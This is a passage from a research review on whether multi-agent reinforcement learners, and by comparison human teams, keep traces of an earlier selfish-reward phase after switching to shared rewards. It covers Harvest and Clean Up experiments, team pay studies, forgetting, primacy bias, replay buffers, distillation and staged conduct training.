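To find each threshold, Willis and colleagues took the stage with the highest return and looked for the largest s that did not do significantly worse. In Harvest, the best stage was s = 0.29 and every stage with a higher s was significantly worse, so they put the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33. In Clean Up, the best stage was s = 0.25, and they put the level between 0.25 and 0.29. The Clean Up estimate is less firm because the return at 0.29 had a p-value of 0.06, which counts as significantly worse only because they set their limit at 0.1. With the more common limit of 0.05, Clean Up would have the same range as Harvest.

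These results are the most direct evidence that groups in the standard games do not stay in selfish equilibria forever. All five Harvest groups had been stripping the field, and all recovered while each agent still kept twice as much of its own reward as under a team reward. Harvest therefore doesn't behave like the game with the raised payoff for mutual defection.

There are also signs that history matters over some range of s. At s = 0.46, the standard deviation in Harvest was larger than the mean, which would fit one or two groups having recovered while the rest had not. By s = 0.29, the groups' results were similar. Agents that had trained alone, and so did not start in any equilibrium, learned to cooperate even slightly above the threshold, though more slowly. Willis and colleagues warn that a group could still settle into selfishness at such values, and recommend the lower threshold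 because it lets groups escape selfishness.

### Other explanations for the recovery

In these experiments, a lower s always came with more training. By the end of the stage at 0.29, the Harvest groups had trained with shared rewards for 45,000 episodes, up from 36,000 at the end of the previous stage. They may have recovered because they had more time, or because of what they had learned at the weaker levels of sharing. Keeping some groups at s = 0.33 for the extra 9,000 episodes would help separate the effect of a lower s from that of more training. If those groups also recovered, the threshold would reflect how slowly agents learn rather than which outcomes are stable. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that longer training or more seeds could change their estimates.

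The selfish start was also relatively mild, since the Harvest agents had harvested sustainably for 9,000 episodes alone and 27,000 in smaller groups before their groups collapsed at five players. They may have recovered by returning to that earlier habit, which agents that had only ever overharvested could not do.

Another weakness is that Willis and colleagues compared each stage with the best stage of the same groups, and all of those stages came after the selfish phase. If that phase had permanently lowered what the groups could achieve, it would have affected every stage, and the comparison would not have shown it. The groups did have room to improve in Harvest, where seven agents collected less than a single agent playing alone, even under team reward. Willis and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of coordinating independent learners, which is plausible, but their design can't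 rule out a lasting effect of selfish training.

The agents that had trained alone also began with individual reward, so they do not settle the question either. The researchers did not test the final cooperators for hidden differences, for example by pairing them with strangers or making apples scarce.

Guo and colleagues trained their agents at a fixed level of sharing from the start, so their runs offer a rough comparison. For each game, they looked for the least sharing that gave at least 95 per cent of the best return. In Clean Up this was s = 0.25, close to Willis and colleagues' estimate. In open Harvest it was the full team reward, s = 0.14. If a selfish past made cooperation harder to reach, Willis and colleagues' agents, which had one, should have needed more sharing than Guo and colleagues' agents. They needed about the same in Clean Up and less in Harvest. This is only weak evidence,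 because the two teams used different maps and tested different values of s, but it shows no sign of lasting harm.

### A helpful habit in the mushroom game

Early training also affected later behaviour in Willis and colleagues' mushroom game, where only the agents that gained companions one at a time came to favour the green mushrooms that benefit everyone.

The rewards explain how the habit formed. Since the players divide the reward for a green mushroom, an agent alone gets twice as much from green as from red. With two players the immediate rewards are equal, and red gives a larger immediate reward only in larger groups. By then, the agents had learned that eating green mushrooms brings a later benefit. Agents that started in the full group rarely learned this, because the benefit arrives many steps after the choice.

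Sharing rewards did not help the agents that already favoured green, and their return fell slightly as s decreased. Willis and colleagues concluded that the game is not a social dilemma by their definition, partly because the group did best when one of its members defected. In Guo and colleagues' version, sharing raised the mean return of agents without the early training in small groups from 232 with individual reward to 415 at s = 0.33. The rules of the two versions differ, but the contrast makes sense if the first agents had already learned from early training what the second learned from shared rewards.

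Both groups in the mushroom experiment had individual reward, with no switch to collective reward before they diverged. The early training left a helpful habit rather than a selfish one. The cause also differs from the one in the payoff tables. A group that eats red mushrooms is not in an equilibrium, because any member would eventually earn more by switching to green on its own, as a perfect learner would. These agents kept eating red because their learning algorithm failed to connect a choice with a reward that came much later.

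## Human teams moved from competition to cooperation

Organisational psychologists have paid teams first for individual results and then for shared results, and compared them with teams that had shared rewards from the beginning. These experiments suggest where to look for traces of early incentives in learning agents, though they can't establish what happens inside one.

### Cutthroat cooperation

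Most of this work comes from a group at Michigan State University. *The Influence of Training and Structure Transitioning On Command and Control Team Performance* (Ilgen and Hollenbeck, 2002) describes the task the group used for much of its research at the time, a military simulation in which a team defends an airspace with vehicles of different capabilities. Newcomers learn the task in 60 to 90 minutes, and the software tracks individual and team performance.

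Beersma, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2003), in *Cooperation, competition, and team performance*, compared pay schemes in 75 four-person teams, none of which switched schemes. Competitive pay made teams faster, and cooperative pay made them more accurate. Barnes, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2011), in *Mixing Individual Incentives and Group Incentives*, explain that speed depends mostly on each person's own effort, which individual pay encourages. Accuracy often depends on information that a teammate has, and teammates have more reason to pass it on when they share the reward.

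Johnson, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Cutthroat cooperation*, used this difference to look for the effects of earlier pay. Some of their teams performed a task twice, first with competitive pay and then with cooperative pay. The second time, these teams were faster and less accurate than other cooperative teams, and their members shared less information. Overall they resembled competitive teams more than cooperative ones, and according to Barnes and colleagues they behaved much like teams that had competitive pay both times. If the task had been scored on speed alone, the switched teams would have looked better than the other cooperative teams.

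Johnson and colleagues found that reduced information sharing partly accounted for the lower accuracy. As an invented example, suppose the switched teams were 10 points less accurate than other cooperative teams, but only 6 points less accurate than cooperative teams that shared equally little information. Reduced sharing would then account for 4 of the 10 points. This analysis is weaker evidence than an experiment on sharing itself, because teams that share little may differ in other ways that also make them inaccurate. Still, it suggests that at least part of the trace lay in how team members dealt with one another.

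Johnson and colleagues argue that moving from cooperation to competition is easier than the reverse. The payoff tables for stable selfish outcomes predict a similar asymmetry without any assumptions about psychology, because starting to cooperate can require more sharing than continuing to cooperate. Human teams could also get stuck in a selfish outcome if members withhold information because they expect nothing in return.

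"Competitive" pay may also differ from the individual reward of the earlier games. In one paper, the Michigan State researchers describe members of competitively rewarded teams as being paid for their own performance, but Barnes and colleagues define competition as a system in which one member's gain tends to be another's loss. If four people compete for a fixed prize, each has a reason to want the others to do badly. An agent on individual reward in Harvest is indifferent to how many apples a rival collects, except when that affects its own supply. The human teams may therefore have started with a more hostile incentive than s = 1, closer to a negative SVO angle, at which an agent prefers others to earn less.

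### Selfish habits or independent ones

Team members also find it hard to become more dependent on one another even when their pay stays the same. In *Asymmetric adaptability*, Moon, Hollenbeck and colleagues compared two ways of dividing work in a command simulation. In a functional team, each member specialises in one part of the task and needs the others for the rest. In a divisional team, each member handles a broad job largely alone. Teams that moved from functional to divisional did better than teams that moved the other way, and differences in coordination helped explain the gap.

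In *Asymmetry in structural adaptation*, Hollenbeck, Ellis and colleagues found a comparable difficulty in 93 four-person teams that changed how they made decisions. Teams had more trouble centralising their decisions after members had been making them separately than going in the opposite direction.

Ilgen and Hollenbeck explain such results with entrainment theory, the idea that a group's habits reinforce themselves and can outlast their usefulness. Members of divisional teams have complex jobs and little need to talk, so they talk less. When the team later needs more communication, its members are starting from a low level. Competitive pay may likewise have taught team members in *Cutthroat cooperation* to work separately, and they may have kept doing so after they stopped wanting to beat one another.

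The remaining difference may not be a selfish trace. If it comes from working separately, it should also appear after a first phase in which people work alone, with no rival to beat. The basic experiment for learning agents includes a solo-first group to test this.

### Talking about roles

Beersma, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2009), in *Cutthroat cooperation: The effects of team role decisions*, tested whether discussing roles helps teams switch from competitive to cooperative pay. Seventy-five four-person teams worked on a complex task under cooperative pay. Some had a history of competitive pay and the others a history of cooperative pay. Without a role discussion, the teams with the competitive history performed worse. When teams first discussed and allocated their roles, the researchers no longer found this disadvantage.

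The improvement came partly from better coordination and partly from what the researchers call unmet expectations regarding conflict. Presumably, people who had been competing expected conflict with their teammates, and the discussion led to less of it than they had feared. Since one conversation could remove the effect of earlier competition, that effect probably didn't reflect a lasting change in what the members wanted. It looks more like uncertainty about who would do what and whether the others could be trusted to do it.

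The evidence for complete removal is limited, however. The 75 teams were split across four conditions (two histories, each with and without a discussion), which leaves fewer than 20 per condition on average, so a small remaining difference could easily go undetected. The teams with a cooperative history had also spent longer working under cooperative pay, like the collective-throughout group among the matched controls, so part of their advantage may come from practice.

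Other attempts to fix a struggling team can make it worse. In *Team Adaptation to Structural Misalignment*, a 2006 conference paper, Johnson, Hollenbeck and colleagues gave 78 four-person teams a structure that didn't suit their task and let them choose what to change. Teams that changed their structure improved. Changing the members made no difference, and changing the team's working methods lowered performance. These teams' problem was their structure, not their pay, but the result fits the idea that discussing roles helps by settling who does what, rather than by encouraging the team to experiment.

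Shared understanding may also be part of the explanation. *Meeting the challenge of workplace change* studied 62 three-person teams of Chinese university students playing a card game in which the task changed. Teams with cooperative rewards adapted better than teams with competitive rewards because their members were better at updating their shared understanding of the situation. The rewards stayed the same, so this is an effect of current incentives, but it suggests that a team emerging from competition may be poorly prepared for any change, including a change of reward.

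### Part-way to shared pay

A gradual switch from individual to group reward has to pass through mixtures of the two, and people do not seem to respond to these in proportion to the share of each. Barnes and colleagues found that team members on mixed pay worked faster but less accurately than those on pure group pay. They also focused on their own tasks and gave less help to teammates who had fallen behind. The researchers argue that mixed pay creates a social dilemma, in which people attend mainly to the part of their pay that they control themselves.

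They also describe an experiment by Quigley and colleagues with 60 pairs of students. Pairs on mixed pay shared less information than pairs on group pay, and did not differ significantly from pairs on purely individual pay. If learning agents reacted the same way, the middle of a slow ramp would give them more practice at selfish behaviour instead of gradually reducing it. In Harvest and Clean Up, though, agents often began to cooperate well before they reached a full team reward, so people's response to mixed pay may not be a good guide to how agents respond.

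The largest study of a real change in pay was Ruth Wageman's, in 1995. Barnes and colleagues report that it covered maintenance employees in 152 groups, all with a history of individual incentives. Some groups kept these incentives, some moved to group incentives and others moved to a mixture. The mixture led to weaker norms of effort and cooperation and to worse performance overall. Barnes and colleagues point out that the employees' history makes this result hard to interpret. Because all the groups shared that history, the study can compare the effects of the later incentives but can't show how the earlier ones contributed.

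### Twenty minutes of cooperation or defection

The team experiments kept the same people together, so it is unclear whether a trace belongs to the group or to each member. Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) studied individuals in *Habits of Virtue*. They had people play a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, then observed how those people treated others in games played only once.

One group played in an environment that favoured cooperation. Each player got 4 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 5 and the other player got 0. After every round, the same two people played again with probability 7/8, so they could expect 7 more rounds. Defecting against a cooperator gained a player 1 immediately, but if the partner defected from then on, the player lost 3 in each later round. The second group played in an environment that favoured defection. A lone defector got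 6, and the chance of another round was only 1/8. Defecting gained a player 2 immediately, and the expected later loss was about 0.43.

Everyone played about 50 rounds in less than 20 minutes. Since the cooperators earned more, the researchers gave the other group a larger starting sum. That group finished with slightly more money, so later differences in generosity could not have come from the cooperators having more. The 96 participants then played the one-off games without knowing how their new partners had behaved.

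| Behaviour in the second stage | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a sum given to a passive recipient | 22.7% | 9.5% |
| Share returned to someone who had trusted the player with money | 33.7% | 22.1% |
| Amount that trusting players expected to get back, out of 150 | 48 | 33 |
| Share given to a passive stranger (separate online experiment) | 27.4% | 16.5% |

The third row shows that the first stage changed people's expectations. Expectations about a partner's choices can't explain the first row, because the recipient had no choice to make. But a player might have reasoned that the recipient was probably as selfish as everyone else in the session, and so deserved little. To address this possibility, Peysakhovich and Rand repeated the test online with 237 people, and the recipients were strangers who had taken no part in the first stage. The difference remained.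 They conclude that the environment had probably changed people's preferences, although they could not completely rule out that beliefs about what others are like explained the difference.

In another experiment with 122 people, those from the cooperative environment were also more willing to pay to punish someone who had treated a third person selfishly. A habit of pressing the "cooperate" button doesn't obviously explain this.

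The researchers think the first stage works by shaping people's automatic responses. The effect was concentrated among the 65 participants who got at least one answer wrong on a short test of whether they stop to check their intuitions. Among the 31 who got everything right, it was not statistically significant. Evidence for the broader theory is mixed. Some experiments that rushed or distracted people found more generosity, and others found no effect.

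The design has three weaknesses as a test for a lasting trace of selfish incentives. First, no group skipped the initial stage, so the gap may come from cooperation making people kinder, from defection making them meaner, or from both. Peysakhovich and Rand expect Americans to behave in one-off games much like the cooperative group, which would mean that defection caused most of the gap, but they did not test this. Second, people in a session influence one another, and the main experiment had six sessions, three per environment. The researchers allowed for this influence in their statistics, but six is still a small number. Third, both environments paid people for their own results, and nobody received a collective reward at any point. The experiment therefore tests whether habits carry over from one set of rules to another, which only resembles a change from individual to shared reward.

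### How long the effect lasts

Peysakhovich and Rand measured behaviour immediately after the first stage, and the studies they review suggest that such effects often fade. In two of these, by Duffy and Ochs and by Fréchette and Yuksel, people moved from repeated games that could sustain cooperation to ones that could not. Cooperation fell quickly from its level in the first decision after the change to a very low level. Johnson and colleagues consider this the easy direction, so the two studies can't show how quickly a habit of defection would disappear.

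Other results in the same review are mixed. Bohnet and Huck found that people behaved the same in a one-off trust game whether they had earlier played repeatedly with one partner or with a series of strangers. Cooper and Stockman found small, short-lived effects of earlier experience in a game about contributing to a common good. Herz and Taubinsky, however, found that experience of highly competitive markets caused a large and persistent drop in people's concern for fairness. Human Resources Online describes another experiment in which people became less cooperative in social dilemmas after competing for prizes. Cooperation fell more when contestants divided the prize according to effort, even though that seems fairer.

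A brief carry-over can have lasting consequences in games with several equilibria, because it can decide which equilibrium a group settles into. Peysakhovich and Rand make this argument, citing work by Brandts and Cooper on games like Romero's, in which everyone's effort is needed.

These findings need to be reconciled with Duffy and Fehr's, whose students had been defecting almost without exception but mostly cooperated in the first round with new payoffs. The results probably differ because cooperation required different things. The students only had to choose the other option, which they could all see had become more attractive. Members of a command team had to start sharing information they had been keeping to themselves and learn whom to ask. Restraint in Harvest and turn-taking in Clean Up are more like what the command teams had to do.

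### From people to learning agents

People who have competed remember who took advantage of them, and they may resent it and expect it to happen again. A simple game-playing agent has no such feelings, and it can't respond to a particular partner's past behaviour unless it can recognise that partner and remember what it did. But the policy it carries over may still be adapted to selfish partners, which can produce similar behaviour. For example, an agent that has learned to strip a patch of resources before its rivals do will act as if it distrusted them.

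An experimenter could separate these possibilities by changing group membership when the rewards switch. Suppose one agent with a selfish past joins six that have always had a team reward. If it soon behaves like the others, while groups made up entirely of formerly selfish agents stay selfish, the trace depends on the agent's partners. If it exploits its new partners for longer than an equally unfamiliar newcomer without a selfish past does, at least part of the trace is in the agent itself.

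The role discussion also has a rough equivalent for agents that can't talk. At the start of the collective phase in Clean Up, an experimenter could briefly make the agents take assigned turns cleaning the river, then let them choose freely again. If formerly selfish groups kept cleaning, that would suggest they had lacked coordination more than willingness. Control groups would need the same period of assigned turns, since it might help them too.

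## What the network and its stored experience retain

Even among new partners, a formerly selfish agent starts the collective phase with the weights it learned during selfish training. Many learning algorithms also store past experience and keep training on it, so the agent may still be learning from its selfish phase long after the reward has changed. Researchers have studied both kinds of carry-over in image classifiers, game-playing agents and language models. None of their experiments moved agents from individual to collective reward, so the results apply to that switch only by analogy.

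### Forgetting and legacy features

Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train on something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This happens because the old and new tasks share the same weights, and nothing in the new training preserves the weight values that the old task needed. Engineers usually treat forgetting as a problem, but it would help after a selfish phase. If forgetting were complete, enough collective training would erase everything the agents had learned in that phase.

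How much a network forgets depends on how it learns the new task. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised training, in which a language model copies fixed example answers. Models lost more of their other abilities when training moved their answers on the new task further from their original ones. Reinforcement learning moved those answers less for the same improvement on the task. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes the difference to the data, because a reinforcement learner trains on its own current outputs and so mostly adjusts what it already does. Agents in a collective phase usually learn this way too, so they are more likely to retain selfish responses to situations that no longer come up.

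Even where the new training reaches, it may not replace everything learned earlier. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers on flawed data for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), then on the full, correct data for another 1,500. They tested three kinds of flaw, each of which faded gradually during the first phase.

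| Data in the first 1,000 epochs | Final error on training images | Final error on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct throughout | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Wrong labels, redrawn every epoch | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Wrong labels that stayed the same until corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| A small set of images that slowly grew | 0.18% | 23.4% |

All the networks ended up almost perfect on the training images. On new images, those that had started with a small set made 58 per cent more errors than those trained on correct data throughout. The latter had 1,000 more epochs of fully correct data, much as agents given collective rewards throughout have more training on those rewards than agents that start out selfish. The extra training is unlikely to explain the gap, because accuracy on new images had stopped improving well before the end.

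Igl and colleagues explain the result with what they call legacy features. A feature is an aspect of the input that the network has learned to respond to, such as an edge or a texture. They propose that a network reuses an old feature that works reasonably well on the new data instead of learning a better one.

To test this, they trained networks for 700 epochs on data with a fixed share of flaws, then for another 800 on correct data. Between the two phases, they measured how useful the early features were by freezing them and training only a new final layer on the correct data. Features that gave around 60 per cent accuracy harmed the final network, while those that gave about 30 per cent and very good ones barely affected it. Apparently, the networks had replaced the nearly useless features but kept the half-useful ones.

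Selfish training in Harvest could well produce features that are only partly useful after a switch to collective rewards. An agent has to recognise apples under either reward, but a selfish agent in a crowded group has little use for judging how many apples a patch needs in order to regrow. After the switch, it might learn restraint using features suited to grabbing apples. It could then match the comparison agents on the maps it trained on but do worse on new ones. Testing only on familiar maps would miss this, just as training accuracy did for the classifiers. Mutlu's digit classifiers also kept different representations after identical later training, which supports this possibility.

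Legacy features are not necessarily permanent. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* that these features survive when weight updates become too small relative to the weights. Weights tend to grow during training. With a common type of optimiser, the effective learning rate is the step size divided by the overall size of the weights, so a network whose weights have doubled learns half as fast at the same step size.

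Lyle and colleagues trained image classifiers on 10, 50 or 100 per cent of a dataset for 70 epochs, then on all of it for another 70. When they kept the weights from growing and raised the learning rate again for the second phase, all three groups ended with the same accuracy on new images. Igl and colleagues had used a constant learning rate, which may partly explain the lasting gap they found. A designer could raise the learning rate when switching agents to collective reward, but this risks making learning unstable. In some Atari games, Lyle and colleagues found that high rates disrupted learning, and they got their best results by raising the rate repeatedly early on and then keeping it low.

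### Too much practice on early experience

Game-playing agents can also learn so much from their first experiences that they make poor use of later ones. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this primacy bias with a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. They recorded 100 steps of experience, updated the network 100,000 times on those steps alone, then resumed normal training. After almost a million new steps, the robot still had not recovered.

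Nobody would train an agent that way in practice, but an agent trained with only nine updates per step had a milder version of the problem and also performed badly. The researchers then gave its stored experience to an agent with fresh weights, and that agent learned quickly. The experience was good enough to learn from, so the problem was in the old agent's weights.

Early experience has a strong influence partly because agents train on their earliest stored records more often than on later ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this happens because the store fills up gradually. Suppose an agent adds one record per step and trains on one chosen at random from the store. By step T, it will have used the record from step i about ln(T/i) times on average. After a million steps, that is 6.9 times for a record from step 1,000 and 0.7 times for one from step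 500,000. If training starts with a selfish phase, the agent therefore trains on records from that phase more often than on later ones.

*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that agents lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning, fastest at the very beginning of training, and that noisy observations make the loss worse. Even a short selfish phase could therefore matter if it comes first. But agents trained on collective reward from the start go through the same sensitive period, and these results don't show that they lose less plasticity.

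Primacy bias makes an agent slow to learn anything new, including cooperation, and an experimenter could mistake this slowness for a selfish disposition. The solo-first control described earlier can help distinguish the two.

Counting a network's inactive units may not reveal how much plasticity it has lost. *AltNet* (2025) notes that nobody has identified the precise cause of the loss. Inactive units can also be harmless. In *PRIME* (2026), a study of multi-agent learning for drones that provide emergency communications, the share of inactive units rose from about 20 to 38 per cent when the researchers reset them less often, with no measurable loss of performance.

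### Options that selfish agents stop trying

Selfish training makes cooperative actions rare, so after a switch an agent may have few chances to discover that they have become worthwhile.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, studied a similar narrowing. They measured coverage, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

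where p is the chance of success on a single attempt. In a controlled experiment, they first taught a network to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others, and then rewarded it for correct answers. Coverage shrank during the reward phase, whereas it did not shrink in networks that began that phase with random weights. Rewarding mainly the rare digits helped at first, but then the network began to forget the common ones. The more uneven the early training had been, the longer the network took to master the rare digits.

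Selfish training can make cooperation rare in the experience that agents later learn from. In one possible version of Clean Up, pollution falls only when two agents clean at once. If each cleans 10 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both clean together 1 per cent of the time, and it takes about 69 occasions to have an even chance of seeing this at least once. If selfish training has reduced each agent's cleaning to 1 per cent of the time, joint cleaning is a hundred times rarer, and an even chance takes about 6,900 occasions.

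A group in this position could seem trapped in an equilibrium when it is only learning slowly. The difference from untrained agents would eventually disappear, but an experiment of ordinary length might end before it does. Temporarily making agents act more randomly freed them from bad equilibria in the models of exploration, and it should speed up discovery here too.

### Earlier rewards can speed up later learning

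Early training can also make later learning easier, although the evidence so far suggests that it makes it harder. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, trained pairs of identical language models on a game in which the model chose A or B twice. One model in each pair was usually rewarded for answering B and then A, and seldom otherwise. Its twin received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both then learned a new task, keeping only their weights from the game.

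The models whose rewards had depended on their own answers learned the new task faster than their twins in all eight pairs. Their improvement, averaged over the measurements during training, was 4.0 percentage points larger. On two of the four target answers, they started behind their twins and overtook them. By the sixteenth update, the two groups had reached the same level.

The two models in each pair had practised different answers, which could explain the gap, so in a second experiment Schulz gave both models the same answers, written in advance, and the same number of rewards. One model always received rewards after the same pair of answers, while the other received them at random. The model with consistent rewards again learned a new task faster, this time in all 16 pairs. In the first experiment, models that had no reward learning at all did about as well as those with unrelated rewards,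 so the gap came more from the benefit of informative rewards than from any harm done by unrelated ones.

An individual reward follows an agent's own actions more closely than a team reward does. By analogy, an early phase of individual rewards could leave agents quicker to learn, so they might learn to cooperate faster after the switch to a team reward. This lasting effect of the selfish phase would help the group.

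These results call for caution, partly because Schulz compared rewards that always depended on the model's answers with rewards that never did, and a team reward falls somewhere in between. The advantage was also weakest when the model had to reverse previously rewarded answers, the task closest to a change from defecting to cooperating. In a replication with eight newly trained starting models, the advantage on this task was only 0.6 points, and the margin of error included zero. However, all the models had kept practising the reversed answer in a separate game, which left less room for a difference.

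Schulz used a simplified mathematical copy of each model to predict, from the weights before the new task began, which model would learn faster. Nearly all of the advantage came from how strongly each training step would change the models' answers, and almost none came from their starting answers. Two groups of agents could likewise behave identically at some point in the collective phase and still respond differently to the next round of training. Experimenters should therefore record the whole course of collective training, not just its end.

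### Resetting layers and copying the policy

If the weights hold the trace, one remedy is to replace some of them. Nikishin and colleagues periodically gave the last layers of an agent's network new random weights while keeping its stored experience. Performance collapsed after each reset, then recovered within a few thousand steps in one example. On a set of simulated-robot tasks, resets raised the typical score from 501 to 656 for one algorithm and from 569 to 762 for another that learned from images. Resets helped most when the agent trained many times on each piece of experience, and at 32 updates per step they more than doubled the first algorithm's score.

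The effect of a reset depends on which layers are reset. A network's early layers turn raw input into features, and its last layers turn those features into actions or estimates of future reward. For Atari games, resetting only the final layer worked best, presumably because the features were hard to relearn. But the features learned under selfish rewards sit in the earlier layers, so an agent with a new final layer could keep features suited to grabbing apples and only learn to use them differently.

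Igl and colleagues replace the whole network without losing the behaviour. Their method, which they call iterated relearning, has four steps:

1. Train the agent as usual for a while.
2. Create a new network with random weights.
3. Train the new network to reproduce the old one's choices and reward estimates in the situations that the agent currently meets.
4. Discard the old network, continue training the new one, and repeat.

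Distillation trains one network to copy another's outputs. In the image experiments, new networks that learned only from the flawed networks' answers to the training images still became as accurate on new images as networks trained on correct data throughout. Distillation also improved average scores on unseen levels in six video games. In one, a climbing game, scores rose on new levels but not on the training levels, as expected if distillation improves the features without changing the learned behaviour.

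For the same reason, copying can't fix an agent that still behaves selfishly. If the agent strips patches during the copying, the new network will learn to strip them too. The method makes more sense late in the collective phase, once visible behaviour has changed and the remaining worry is what the old weights still contain.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, 2025) show that this worry is reasonable. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs on both English and Korean text, until the two agreed almost perfectly. When both models later trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same English-only outputs, learned Korean about as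 slowly as the English-only model. This suggests that the formerly bilingual model's weights still held knowledge of Korean that didn't appear in its outputs, and that the third model didn't acquire this knowledge by imitating outputs.

Starting from random weights takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old network only partially. They shrank its weights and added random noise, then trained it to copy the outputs of the undamaged version. At its strongest, this method matched the resistance of a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation.

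Knowing Korean is an ability, whereas selfishness is a way of using abilities, so the result may not carry over completely, but it does suggest a useful experiment. After the collective phase, a researcher could train a fresh network to copy a formerly selfish agent's behaviour, then give both an incentive to defect. If only the original started defecting quickly, its old weights would be the likely cause. The training would have to cover a wide range of situations, because the new network's behaviour elsewhere would depend on how it generalised.

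### Stored experience with old rewards

Some algorithms, including PPO, use each batch of experience for a few updates and then discard it. Others store experience in a large replay buffer and train on random samples from it. Each record usually contains the situation, the agent's action, the reward and the situation that followed. The program calculates the reward at the time, so if the designer later changes how much of its own reward each agent keeps, the rewards in old records stay the same unless someone recalculates them.

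Suppose five agents switch from individual to team rewards, and half of one agent's stored records come from the selfish phase. The table shows the rewards for three kinds of moment in those records.

| What happened | Reward in old records | Reward in new records | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ate an apple, and nobody else did | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| The agent left an apple, and two others ate one each | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
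| The agent cleaned the river, and three others ate one each | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The last column is exactly what the agent would receive if it kept 60 per cent of its own reward (s = 0.6). More generally, if a fraction ρ of the records has old rewards, the effective self-interest is

s<sub>effective</sub> = ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

If old and new records cover the same situations, the agent learns as if s were 0.6, even though the designer has set it to 0.2. In situations that arose mostly during the selfish phase, the effective value is closer to 1.

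In Willis and colleagues' version of Harvest, groups of seven recovered once each agent kept 29 per cent of its reward. If such a group learned from a store that retained all its experience, ρ would have to fall to about 0.17 before the effective value reached that level, which would require a collective phase nearly five times as long as the selfish phase. This estimate is rough, but it shows how a group could stay selfish under full team reward because its store still held rewards recorded in the selfish phase.

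The program can easily avoid this error by storing each agent's reward separately and applying the current value of s whenever it draws a record. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) uses this approach for a mining cart that collects two kinds of ore and burns fuel, while the prices of all three change during training. The program stores separate amounts for each ore and for fuel, and multiplies them by the latest prices. Linear mixing works the same way, with agents' rewards in place of the amounts of ore and fuel. Inequity aversion takes more work because it depends on running totals, which the program would have to rebuild from complete episodes.

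Even with correct rewards, old experience may not represent what agents encounter after the switch. Abels and colleagues note that experience collected by a policy suited to one set of reward weights can harm learning under another. Experience stored while selfish agents played Harvest would contain many stripped fields and few patches left to regrow. It would also reflect how the other agents behaved when they were selfish. Leaving an apple seldom helps if a rival takes it a moment later, even when the rival's apple counts toward the team's reward, because the patch still doesn't regrow.

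Their solution is to keep a collection of complete episodes in which the amounts of ore and fuel differ as much as possible. This improved every algorithm they tested. In Harvest, a similar rule would keep the occasional episode in which agents happened to leave enough apples.

Another part of their design would make selfishness less likely to fade. The network receives the current prices as an input, and each update trains it on those prices and on a randomly chosen earlier set, so that it doesn't forget what to do if those earlier prices return. An agent built this way, with s as its input, would keep being trained on its selfish policy throughout the collective phase, and anyone could bring that policy back by setting s to 1.

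Deleting all old records at the switch is simpler but can hurt performance. Nikishin and colleagues found that agents did much worse when resets also emptied the store of records. Those agents' reward never changed, though, so their old records were still accurate. After a change of reward, resetting the network but keeping uncorrected records could be the worst combination, because the network would relearn selfish behaviour from the old rewards.

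An experimenter can test whether selfish training leaves its trace in the network or in the stored experience by separating the two. One formerly selfish agent keeps its network but starts with no stored experience. Another keeps its stored experience, with corrected rewards, but starts with a new network. If only the first agent is slow to cooperate, the trace is in the network's weights.

### Training for the task first and for conduct later

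In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) calculate how long the effect of early rewards lasts in a simple learner. Their agent repeatedly chooses between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. In the first phase, the environment always rewards it for completing the task. In the second, people reward it only for obeying the rule, so completing the task counts as a violation. This order resembles a move from selfish to collective reward, although no agent receives a share of another's reward in either phase.

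The learner chooses each action as often as it has seen that action rewarded. After n exposures to the situation in the task-only phase and m in the later phase, its chance of a violation is

(α + n) / (α + β + n + m)

α and β represent the learner's starting assumptions, as if it had already seen the task rewarded α times and good conduct rewarded β times. With both set to 1, a learner that has had 100 task-only exposures starts the second phase with a 99 per cent chance of a violation. That chance falls to 50 per cent after 100 exposures in the second phase, and to 5 per cent after 1,918.

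Brennan and colleagues compare this with a learner that forgets by moving its estimate 10 per cent of the way towards the latest outcome after each exposure. The table shows both rules applied to early phases of different lengths.

| Task-only exposures | Counts everything: exposures to reach 50% | Counts everything: to reach 5% | Moves 10% each time: to reach 50% | Moves 10% each time: to reach 5% |
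|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 208 | 5 | 27 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,918 | 7 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19,018 | 7 | 29 |

The learner that counts all its experience takes about ten times as long to undo a selfish phase that is ten times as long, but for the learner that forgets, lengthening the phase soon stops adding to the recovery time.

The figures for 5 per cent probably overstate the problem for game-playing agents. The counting learner matches its behaviour to the frequency of past rewards, so it keeps violating the rule occasionally while the old exposures remain a noticeable share of the total. Most game-playing agents try to maximise reward, so they would switch once they had seen good conduct rewarded more often than the task. This takes about 100 exposures in the middle row.

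The researchers then tested small neural networks in 144 situations that differed in how valuable the task was and how serious a violation would be. In 60 of these situations, people never rewarded completing the task. The networks first trained for 2,000 task-only rounds, or about 14 exposures to each situation, and then for 20,000 rounds in which people's judgments set the rewards. The networks learned to predict which action would be rewarded and acted on that prediction.

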